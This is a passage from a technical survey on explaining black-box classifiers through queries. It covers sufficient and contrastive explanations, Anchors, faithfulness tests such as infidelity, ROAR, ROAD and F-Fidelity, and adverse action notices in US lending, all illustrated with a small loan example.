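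The search assumes a single threshold. Suppose the lender rejects incomes below 30,000 and between 40,000 and 50,000, and approves all others. The search tests 50,000, which is approved, then 25,000, which is rejected, and closes in on 30,000. The applicant on 52,000 would wrongly conclude that any income above 30,000 is safe. If the lender instead approved only incomes between 20,000 and 80,000, both ends of the search range would have the same label and the search could not start.

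A coarse grid reduces this risk. Querying every 1,000 from 0 to 100,000 takes 101 queries, and seven halvings then narrow each interval whose two endpoints have different labels. A band of rejections narrower than 1,000 can still fall between two grid points.

Noise is a more serious problem for halving than for averaging, because one wrong label makes the search discard the half that contains the threshold. If each label is right 90% of the time, a search of 14 single queries has a 77% chance of at least one error. Taking the majority of nine queries at each step lowers this to about 1% but requires 126 queries in total. A sampled model's approval rate may pass gradually through one half near the threshold, and no number of repeats makes the label there reliable, so the search can find only the approximate income at which the rate crosses one half.

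### Sets that fix the label and sets that change it

Yes-or-no features have no threshold to find, but one can ask which features are enough for the decision. A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the same label whatever values the other features take. A label-changing set, or contrastive explanation, is a minimal set of features that can change the label if they take other values while the rest stay fixed. In both definitions, "minimal" means that no feature can be dropped from the set without losing the stated property.

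The approved loan applicant has two sufficient reasons, {steady income, no recent default} and {low debt, no recent default}. The label-changing sets are {no recent default} and {steady income, low debt}. Leave-one-out finds only {no recent default}.

Every sufficient reason must share a feature with every label-changing set. Otherwise one could hold the sufficient reason fixed, alter the label-changing set, and get a different label, which contradicts the guarantee. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every label-changing set, and vice versa. In the loan example, a set that overlaps both label-changing sets must contain default history and either income or debt, so the two sufficient reasons are default history with income and default history with debt. These sets show that income and debt can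 substitute for each other, which a list of numbers does not show. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that Shapley values can even conflict with such sets.

A guarantee that holds "whatever values the others take" normally covers impossible combinations. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) restricts the guarantee to possible inputs, which can make explanations shorter but also adds redundant ones. Its example is a classifier that outputs 1 for anyone who is female or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, either fact is sufficient, but "pregnant" covers fewer people, all of whom "female" also covers. Cooper and Amgoud therefore discard an explanation if another covers all the same possible inputs and more. This rule cannot separate the default flag and the postcode flag, because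 they always agree and so cover the same people. As with conditional removal, the postcode flag still appears in an explanation even though the classifier ignores it.

### Anchors, step by step

A guarantee for every input is hard to establish with queries, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, settle for a rule that holds with high probability. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets, such as "credit score at most 649", which predicts the same label for other inputs that meet them. For a rule $A$ and an input $x$,

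$$\text{precision}(A)=\Pr\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z \text{ meets } A\bigr),\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=\Pr\bigl(z \text{ meets } A\bigr)$$

where $z$ is a random perturbation. For tables, the method uses marginal removal for the features outside the rule. For text, it replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates the precision of every extension, keeps the ten best, and extends those in turn. A rule qualifies once the lower confidence bound on its precision exceeds a target, usually 0.95. Among qualifying rules, the method selects the one with the highest coverage. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default software instead minimizes the number of conditions, because calculating coverage can require a lot of computation.

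For the loan applicant, with each replacement equally likely to be 0 or 1, the candidates are:

| Conditions in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 1 |
| No recent default | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Steady income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No recent default, steady income | 1 | 0.25 |
| No recent default, low debt | 1 | 0.25 |
| Steady income, low debt | 0.5 | 0.25 |

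Two rules reach the target, and both are sufficient reasons. The method returns only one, so the applicant does not learn that the other exists.

The result changes with the background data. If 80% of people have a steady income and 80% have low debt, independently, only 4% have neither. "No recent default" then has a precision of 0.96 and qualifies as an anchor by itself. Someone with no recent default but neither a steady income nor low debt would read the rule and wrongly expect approval.

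To avoid wasting queries on rules with low precision, Anchors uses KL-LUCB, a multi-armed bandit algorithm for finding the best of several options in as few trials as possible. Each query tests whether the label stays the same under one random perturbation. At each step, the algorithm samples the rule with the highest estimated precision and, among the other rules, the one with the highest upper confidence bound, so most queries go to the close contenders. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is at most 0.1 above the first rule's lower bound. Confirming a precision just above the target still takes many queries, such as roughly 1,000 to confirm that 0.96 exceeds 0.95.

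Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a classifier's output on new inputs. They showed 26 students explanations from LIME or Anchors and let them answer "I don't know". After one explanation of an income classifier, students were right in 100% of the cases they answered with an anchor, compared with 68% with LIME. They answered only 43% of cases with an anchor, compared with 89% with LIME, because an anchor shows where it applies. The accuracy advantage disappeared after a second explanation on the same data, when students were right in 87% of the cases they answered with anchors and 90% with LIME.

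Inputs near a decision boundary get long rules. When a model gave one person a 0.57 probability of having a high income, the anchor needed nine of the twelve features. A long rule can therefore signal a marginal case even when the interface hides the score, but such a rule applies to very few other people.

### How probable is sufficient enough?

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) instead uses conditional removal to measure the probability that the label stays the same. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, anchors with a precision target of 0.95 kept the label only 66% of the time by this measure. The anchors had met that target under a different distribution, so the gap mainly reflects the removal rule. The gap still matters to a user who takes 0.95 to be the success rate on realistic images.

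Their own method chooses at most $k$ features that give the highest expected score. The score allows it to distinguish a bare majority from near certainty, and it also provides a lower bound on the probability that the label survives:

$$\Pr(\text{same label}) > \frac{\text{expected score}-T}{U-T}$$

Here $T$ is the cut-off for approval and $U$ is the highest score possible with the kept features. If $T$ is 0.5, $U$ is 1 and the expected score is 0.9, at least 80% of completions keep the approval. The ten-pixel explanations of the digits kept the label 99% of the time.

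Guaranteeing the label takes more features than making it highly probable. On census data with 11 features, Wang and colleagues needed 4.3 features on average for a guarantee, but only two for an average probability of 0.95. Anchors did equally well there, reaching 0.98 with two features, so its failure on the digits does not extend to every dataset. Computing the expected score exactly requires a model of the data and access to the classifier's trees, so someone with only labels has to estimate the same-label probability by sampling.

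In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) explain a classifier using only its labels. They query it on random inputs, then use a constraint solver to find the short rule that best fits the labels. With 1,000 samples and up to five conditions per rule, their rules had lower error than Anchors' rules on all 25 datasets, although the solver often took a full minute and Anchors took less than a second. The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because Koriche and colleagues blame some of Anchors' worst results on rules that predicted a different label from the classifier's, which the definition of an anchor does not allow. The theoretical guarantee for their method holds only on average over inputs, so a particular applicant may still get a poor rule.

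### Why queries cannot prove sufficiency

Suppose 1,000 random completions of a rule all keep the label. If the true rate of exceptions were $\varepsilon$, the chance of missing them all would be $(1-\varepsilon)^{1000}$. This falls below 5% when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.3%. Jin and colleagues use the same calculation to test whether adding features to an explanation changes the label. In one of their examples, the regions LIME selected from a photograph were enough for the label "loggerhead sea turtle", but revealing three more regions changed it to "coral reef".

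A bound of 0.3% still allows many exceptions. If a rule leaves 20 yes-or-no features free, there are about a million completions, and some 3,000 of them could have the other label. If there is just one exception, 1,000 random queries have a 0.1% chance of finding it. The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the completions were sampled. A lender's program that rejects one rare combination of occupation and postcode would pass a test on typical applicants, but an applicant with that combination would still be rejected. Finally, the bound assumes that the user chose the rule before making the 1,000 queries. A user who searches through many candidate rules needs a fresh sample to test the one selected.

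One query can prove that a set of features can change the label. If changing income and debt leads to a rejection, this is true of those two features whatever the classifier does on other inputs. *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a set that changes the label within a sample of queries also changes it in the full classifier, though a smaller set might do so too. But a set that looks sufficient for the label within the sample may not be sufficient in the full classifier, unless the sample includes every input that the set covers.

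That condition is easy to meet in the loan example, where {steady income, no recent default} covers only two inputs, so two queries are enough to prove the rule. But with 20 yes-or-no features, a rule with three conditions covers 131,072 inputs. 1,000 queries are enough to prove a rule only if it has at least 11 conditions, leaving at most nine features free.

Some methods guarantee a weaker property, that no queried input contradicts the rule, but Anchors does not guarantee even this. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with a random forest and five yes-or-no features. Anchors returned a rule with three conditions, which only four inputs meet, and the forest gave one of those four the other label. The paper's method, CovAXp, finds rules that no sampled input contradicts, although inputs outside the sample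 still can. Its rules had an average of 2.48 conditions, compared with 2.36 for the shortest possible rules.

### Proofs from the model itself

Someone who can read the model can check sufficiency without sampling. Logical methods translate the model's trees or rules into formulas and ask a solver whether any input has the kept values but a different label. If the solver proves that none exists, the set is sufficient. To shorten the set, the method tries dropping each feature in turn and keeps it only if the guarantee would fail without it. Starting with all three loan features, it can drop low debt, but then has to keep both steady income and no recent default. Trying to drop steady income first gives the other sufficient reason.

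Checking sufficiency is co-NP-complete, as Cooper and Amgoud note, so no known algorithm is fast for every classifier. Many practical cases are easier. For a single decision tree, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a fast way to compute all label-changing sets. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) reports that solvers have explained random forests faster than heuristic methods. Marques-Silva also criticizes model-agnostic explanations because the same explanation can fit both an approved and a declined loan application. A proof of sufficiency rules this out, but it requires a complete logical description of the model, which a lender's customers do not have.

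*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee for boosted trees, though proven, covers the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. If the model predicts approval, for example, holding fixed the features listed in the explanation ensures the same prediction, but the score could still be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.99.

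## How is an explanation tested against the classifier's behaviour?

Someone who has the model can prove that a sufficient reason is correct. An attribution such as 2/3 for default history and 1/6 each for income and debt is harder to check, because there are usually no known correct values to compare it with. Researchers instead test its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the classifier does. Most tests derive a prediction from the attribution, such as which feature's removal will change the output most, and then query the classifier to check it.

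Faithfulness is separate from the classifier's accuracy. If a lender's classifier rejects a reliable borrower because of a mistyped debt figure, the decision is wrong, but an explanation that attributes it to the debt figure is faithful. Faithfulness is also separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The weight that Ribeiro and colleagues found on the word "Posting" was implausible but faithful. Sarpong and Commey warn that some popular image tests do not separate the two. These tests compare a heatmap with a box that a person drew around the object, and the two can match perfectly even if the classifier relied on the background.

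Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), measure it by the largest change in the attribution $\phi$ within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\text{max-sensitivity}=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

A method that gave every applicant 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing. The loan classifier's Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for the approved applicant, but all zero for someone who differs only in having a recent default. This instability is justified because the classifier rejects the second person whichever features remain. Still, Yeh and colleagues found that the right amount of smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness.

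### Tests that need only queries

Yeh and colleagues also introduced infidelity, which measures how well an attribution forecasts changes in the output. When several features are removed, their attributions should add up to the fall in output. With $D$ for all the features, $v$ for the value function and $R$ for a random set of removed features,

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i-\bigl(v(D)-v(D\setminus R)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

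Lower is better. The original definition also allows other perturbations, such as adding noise.

Other tests use only the set $K$ of features that the explanation ranks highest:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=v(D)-v(D\setminus K),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=v(D)-v(K)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the top features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top features are kept, so lower is better. A good sufficiency score is much weaker than a sufficient reason, because the score depends on one choice of replacement values, while a sufficient reason must hold for all of them. If the classifier returns a hard label and approves the original input, both measures can only be 0 or 1 for that input and a fixed reference, so they usually need averaging over many inputs or background rows.

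The deletion and insertion curves used earlier to compare image methods plot these measurements as $K$ grows. A lower score is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion.

These numbers mean little without a control. A deletion score of 0.2 may be excellent for one classifier but worse than chance for another that fails whenever a few pixels are missing. The usual control is a random ranking tested in the same way. Burger's skill score similarly compares a surrogate with a constant.

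The test should also use perturbations that were not used to fit the explanation. Suppose an ordinary least-squares fit has 100 coefficients and uses 200 random masks. If the interactions it misses behave like random noise, its average squared error is about half that of the best possible linear fit on those masks, but about twice that of the best possible linear fit on new ones. Testing on the original masks would therefore understate the explanation's squared error by a factor of about four.

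### Three explanations of the same approval

The loan classifier has only three features, so every possible removal can be tested. The table compares the three attributions from earlier sections with a control that gives each feature an equal share. Each attribution lists its values for default history, income and debt, in that order.

| Attribution | Infidelity, all eight removal sets | Infidelity, single removals |
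|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight linear fit (0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Shapley values (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Leave-one-out (1, 0, 0) | 0.125 | 0 |
| Equal shares (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.125 | 0.222 |

Over all eight removal sets, the linear fit is the best of the three and leave-one-out is the worst. Over single removals, the order reverses. Most of the difference comes from removing income and debt together, which lowers the output by 1. The linear fit predicts a fall of 0.5, the Shapley values predict a fall of 0.33, and leave-one-out predicts no fall. This error alone makes leave-one-out only as accurate as the equal shares, which do not show which feature matters most.

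Both results are expected from how the attributions are computed. For any distribution of removals, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares fit to the drops in output. This is the equal-weight linear fit if all eight sets are equally likely, and leave-one-out if only single removals occur. Shapley values minimize the same error under KernelSHAP's weights. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing explanations minimize infidelity for some choice of perturbation. A low infidelity score may therefore mean only that the test used the same perturbation as the explanation method.

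Each attribution does better than a random control in which its three numbers are shuffled among the features. Shuffling raises the average infidelity over all eight sets to 0.15 for the linear fit, 0.17 for the Shapley values and 0.29 for leave-one-out.

Tests that use only the ranking cannot distinguish between the three attributions, because all of them put default history first and rank the other two features equally. Each has a comprehensiveness of 1 when default history is removed and a sufficiency of 1 when only default history is kept. That sufficiency is the worst possible value, since the applicant also needs income or debt for approval. All three score 0.25 on deletion and 0.5 on insertion, while random orders average 0.42 on both. The order income, default history, debt also scores 0.5 on insertion, so the insertion test cannot show that default history matters most.

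*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a simpler score, the share of inputs for which perturbing the top-ranked feature changes the output more than perturbing the bottom-ranked one. All three attributions pass this test on the loan applicant, but a random ranking also passes one time in three. The test can catch a badly wrong ranking but reveals little about the attribution values.

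### When the test and the explainer share a removal rule

The choice of replacement values can also determine which method scores better, even for a linear model. Suppose a lender's score is twice the number of years in the current job plus the number of years at the current address, and an applicant has 1 year in the job and 5 at the address. Setting the job to 0 lowers the score by 2, and setting the address to 0 lowers it by 5. Adding random noise with an average size of half a year instead changes the score by an average of 1 for the job and 0.5 for the address. The job therefore matters more under noise, although the address matters more when values are replaced with 0.

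Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models in general, the method that scores best on the deletion test depends on how the test alters the features. When the test replaces features with zeros, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients get the best possible score. When it adds uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. The researchers also tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement, so someone could choose a test that favours a particular method.

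This also affects studies that use a fidelity score to decide whether methods are interchangeable. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, compared four ways to rank database columns by their importance to a neural network's predictions. Masking one column at a time often gave results similar to Shapley estimates, so they suggest it as a substitute that needs less computation. Their quality measure masks or keeps columns, and three of the four methods also work by masking, so a good score is weaker support for the substitution than the agreement between rankings. That agreement was strong when the network predicted a quantity but weaker when it predicted a class, which makes it less reliable for classifiers.

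One response is to test the attribution under several rules for removing features, including at least one that the explainer did not use. If the attribution beats a random ranking under all of them, the result does not depend on the explainer and the test sharing a rule. If it beats a random ranking only under the explainer's own rule, researchers should report that. Testing several rules takes more queries but needs no access to the model's internals.

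### When removal creates unfamiliar inputs

Tests that remove features, like explainers that remove them, may create inputs unlike anything in the training data. A fall in output after removing the top features could therefore mean that they mattered, or that the classifier behaves erratically on damaged inputs. In a medical example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), covering irrelevant parts of a scan shifted a classifier's predictions towards "healthy", even with the tumour still visible. An outsider can detect this bias by covering random parts of many inputs and checking whether the classifier starts to favour some classes.

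Insertion is especially affected by abnormal images because it starts from an input with everything removed. In Picard and colleagues' experiments, about 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from normal, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion rankings changed much less with the replacement than deletion rankings did, but this may not be an advantage, because methods score well on insertion if they quickly make the image look normal again, whatever the replacement.

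Picard and colleagues found that no common pixel replacement both removed the information and kept the images normal. Some replacements still produced confident class predictions when they filled the whole image. They instead construct an image that produces no activity in the network's penultimate layer and take replacement pixels from it. This requires access to the network's internals, so someone who can only send queries cannot use it.

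### Removing features and retraining

In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the tester computes an attribution for every image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with a fixed value, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. This way, the network is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. The tester repeats the training five times for each attribution method and each share of pixels removed. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the attribution identified informative pixels.

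A small fall in accuracy is ambiguous. The classifier that approves anyone whose default flag is 1 ignores a postcode flag that always has the same value, so a correct attribution gives all the credit to the default flag. ROAR removes that flag and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the postcode flag instead and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. This happens because ROAR measures whether the remaining data contains information about the label, even if the original classifier did not use that information.

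Retraining is also impossible for a fixed black box because it needs the training data and would test a different classifier. The same reasons ruled out the first version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* that ROAR scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot assess one person's explanation.

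ROAR can also mislead because the removed region itself can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The new network can read the class from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the attribution a bad score.

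Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on nothing but the masks, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They separate the leak from the information that the test is supposed to measure. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask, $x'$ for the altered image and $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another,

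$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The last term offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered image, for example when every removed pixel has the same colour.

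### ROAD and F-Fidelity

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the mask hard to see by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Because some neighbours may also be missing, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together.

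To check the result, Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings should agree. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the rank correlation was about 0 with or without retraining. With ROAD's replacement, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, so they recommend skipping retraining. This reduced the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

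Once the attribution has been computed, ROAD without retraining needs only queries to the classifier. But agreement between two removal orders does not prove that either is right, and 0.58 is well short of full agreement. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that averaging neighbours makes sense only for images. The columns of a loan application, for example, have no neighbours in this sense.

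*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies another weakness. Blurring an attribution map often improved its ROAR score and, in most comparisons, its ROAD score, even though the blur uses only the map and so adds no information about the classifier. A better score can be justified, because blurring can remove noise from a map. But someone can also raise a method's score by reshaping its maps, without learning anything more about the classifier.

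*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share, to prepare it for missing features in the test. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, never more than that share. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, they carry no information about the class, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method. R-Fidelity, an earlier test, also removes a random selection of the top features, but it queries the original classifier.

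To get explanations with a known order of quality, Zheng and colleagues took maps from two gradient methods and replaced between 0 and 100% of each with noise. A good test should rank the less noisy versions higher. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the true order when the tests removed the most important pixels. A value of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and a negative value means the test tended to rank noisier maps higher.

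| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Plain removal and ROAR both ranked noise above Grad-CAM's maps on CIFAR-100. Plain removal probably did so because Grad-CAM marks one compact region, while removing the pixels marked by noise leaves holes all over the picture and damages it more. F-Fidelity was the only test with a positive correlation in every column, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four and needs only queries to the classifier.

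Removing the least important pixels instead gave a correlation of 1.00 for all four tests in all four columns. An outsider testing an image classifier can therefore learn more from this order than from the usual one. This order had no such advantage on a dataset of sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults, where its correlations ranged from 0.22 for plain removal to 0.86 for F-Fidelity. On film-review sentences, all the tests did well in both orders.

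Fine-tuning requires a copy of the classifier, and Singh and colleagues object that it alters the model one wants to explain. This objection does not apply if the developer deploys the fine-tuned model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach for text, training a language model on partly masked inputs so that inputs with words removed resemble its training data. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. A lender could do the same, but its customers could not because they don't control which model is deployed.

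Even with better replacement values, the deletion score depends on the order of the pixels and not on how many the explanation marks. Singh and colleagues compared two explanations of one image of a digit, one marking 25% of the pixels as important and the other 89%. Both got a deletion score of 0.118, so the score did not penalize the second explanation for marking nearly everything.

### Randomisation checks

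Some checks change the classifier rather than the input. In the model-randomisation check, the tester replaces a network's weights with random values and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. In the data-randomisation check, the tester trains a new network on shuffled labels and compares its explanations with those of the original network. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, fails both checks. They consider the checks necessary but not sufficient, since an explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

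Neither check is possible with queries alone, because one requires write access to the weights and the other the training data. As a weaker substitute that needs no further queries, the user can shuffle the recorded outputs among the perturbed copies and recompute the attribution. Any pattern that persists across repeated shuffles comes from the masks or the method rather than the classifier. For RISE, this would reveal the background noise in its maps.

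### Why the tests disagree

In practice, Sarpong and Commey note, the method that one faithfulness test ranks highest is often the lowest on another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this disagreement is not measurement error. They describe a test by three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. For an explanation $e$ of the score $s$ at input $x$,

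$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

Here $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons, $\ell$ assesses one comparison $\omega$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments. The paper rewrites eight published tests in this form and proves that each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Test | Changed inputs | Good result | Combined by |
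|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Attributions forecast the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size removed | Summed attributions track the fall in score | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top features replaced, a few more each time | Score falls early | Average |
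| Prediction gap, important features | Top features perturbed | Score moves either way | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored, a few more each time | Score recovers early | Average |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | All other features perturbed | Score stays still | Average |

The form does not cover ROAR, which changes the model as well as the inputs.

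Small differences in these choices can change the score. For the loan applicant, when features are removed one at a time, the linear fit, the Shapley values and leave-one-out all have a faithfulness correlation of 1, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the numbers. When features are removed in pairs, the correlation is undefined, because removing any two leads to rejection and the output always falls by the same amount.

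Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features that scores 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions, using single removals for infidelity and each attribution's top two features for the other two tests.

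| Attribution to features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each test, and the one with a perfect infidelity score comes last on the other two. Removing feature 1 lowers the model's score more than removing any other single feature, but keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of 1, because most of the score depends on combinations of features. All the tests use the same removal rule and exact outputs, so sampling error and differences in replacement values cannot explain the disagreement. The model is not unusual either, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof establishes that rankings can reverse between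 tests, but not how often they do.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three sources of disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share an idea but make it precise in different ways, or they may measure the same quantity with different errors. They favour the second as the reason the eight tests disagree. A reader can take an attribution as a forecast of changes in the score, as a ranking, or as a way to select a few features that are enough for the decision, and each reading calls for a different test. The right test therefore depends on how people will use the explanation.

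This account fits the loan example, where the best attribution changed with the removals included in the test, but it does not fit all the evidence. When noise scores better than Grad-CAM under plain removal, the cause is more likely a defect in the measurement than another legitimate reading of the map. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the reference values for removed features, can be a matter of purpose in one setting and of measurement error in another.

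### Telling applicants why a lender refused credit

The choice of test has legal consequences for US lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state the "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring faithfulness. In 2022, the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that the requirements also applied to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

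The rules do not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, and lenders need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores, measured as log odds of default, among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

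Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure always picks the notice that does best on a particular faithfulness test. The test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with those of the reference profile, choosing the groups with KernelSHAP's weights. It computes the correlation between the fall in the score and the share of the notice's factors that were in the group. The bank's method is therefore automatically faithful by this standard, but whether the standard suits a credit notice is an open question.

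A refusal notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant see where the application fell short. A reference profile just above the approval threshold suits both purposes. One of the official examples also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

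Interactions between factors are harder to settle. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

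Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. In the small loan example, an applicant with none of the three features would get no reasons, because no single change leads to approval. Shapley values would still rank the default first. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules do not specify which approach to use, and that a lender using Shapley values should justify how it treats joint effects. A notice that also draws on single changes would better serve an applicant who wants to correct an error, and checking those changes takes only one extra query per factor.

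### What an explanation should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting an attribution. The checklist for the approved loan applicant's Shapley values fits in a short table.

| What to report | For the approved applicant |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Open to queries only; 1 for approve, 0 for reject |
| Features and display | Three yes-or-no features, not grouped; signed values |
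| Reference | An applicant with none of the three features |
| Removal rule | Removed features take the reference's values |
| Coalitions or samples used | All eight coalitions |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, linearity |
| Approximation and randomness | None; exact values from eight queries |
| Randomisation checks | Not possible without the weights or training data |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity 0.083 over all removals and 0.056 over single removals; max-sensitivity 0.71 when one feature changes |
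| Known failure modes | Numbers do not show that income and debt can substitute for each other; another reference could change them |

The checklist requires at least one randomisation check, which an outsider cannot provide. A report based on queries should therefore say that the check was impossible and, if the method uses random masks, give the result of shuffling the outputs. The checklist also requires only one measure of faithfulness. Since a favourable one almost always exists, Sarpong and Commey recommend using several and reporting where they disagree. Shanklin and colleagues' analysis suggests that the report should also explain why the chosen test suits the use of the explanation. For an applicant who can change only one thing, the relevant figure is the infidelity of 0.056 over single removals, but 0.083 is more relevant if several things might change at once.

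## How well do these methods do when the right answer is known?

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a classifier whose rule they know. They apply the method as if the classifier were a black box, then compare the explanation with the rule. They either write the rule themselves (a planted rule) or train a glass-box model, one simple enough to read directly, on real data.

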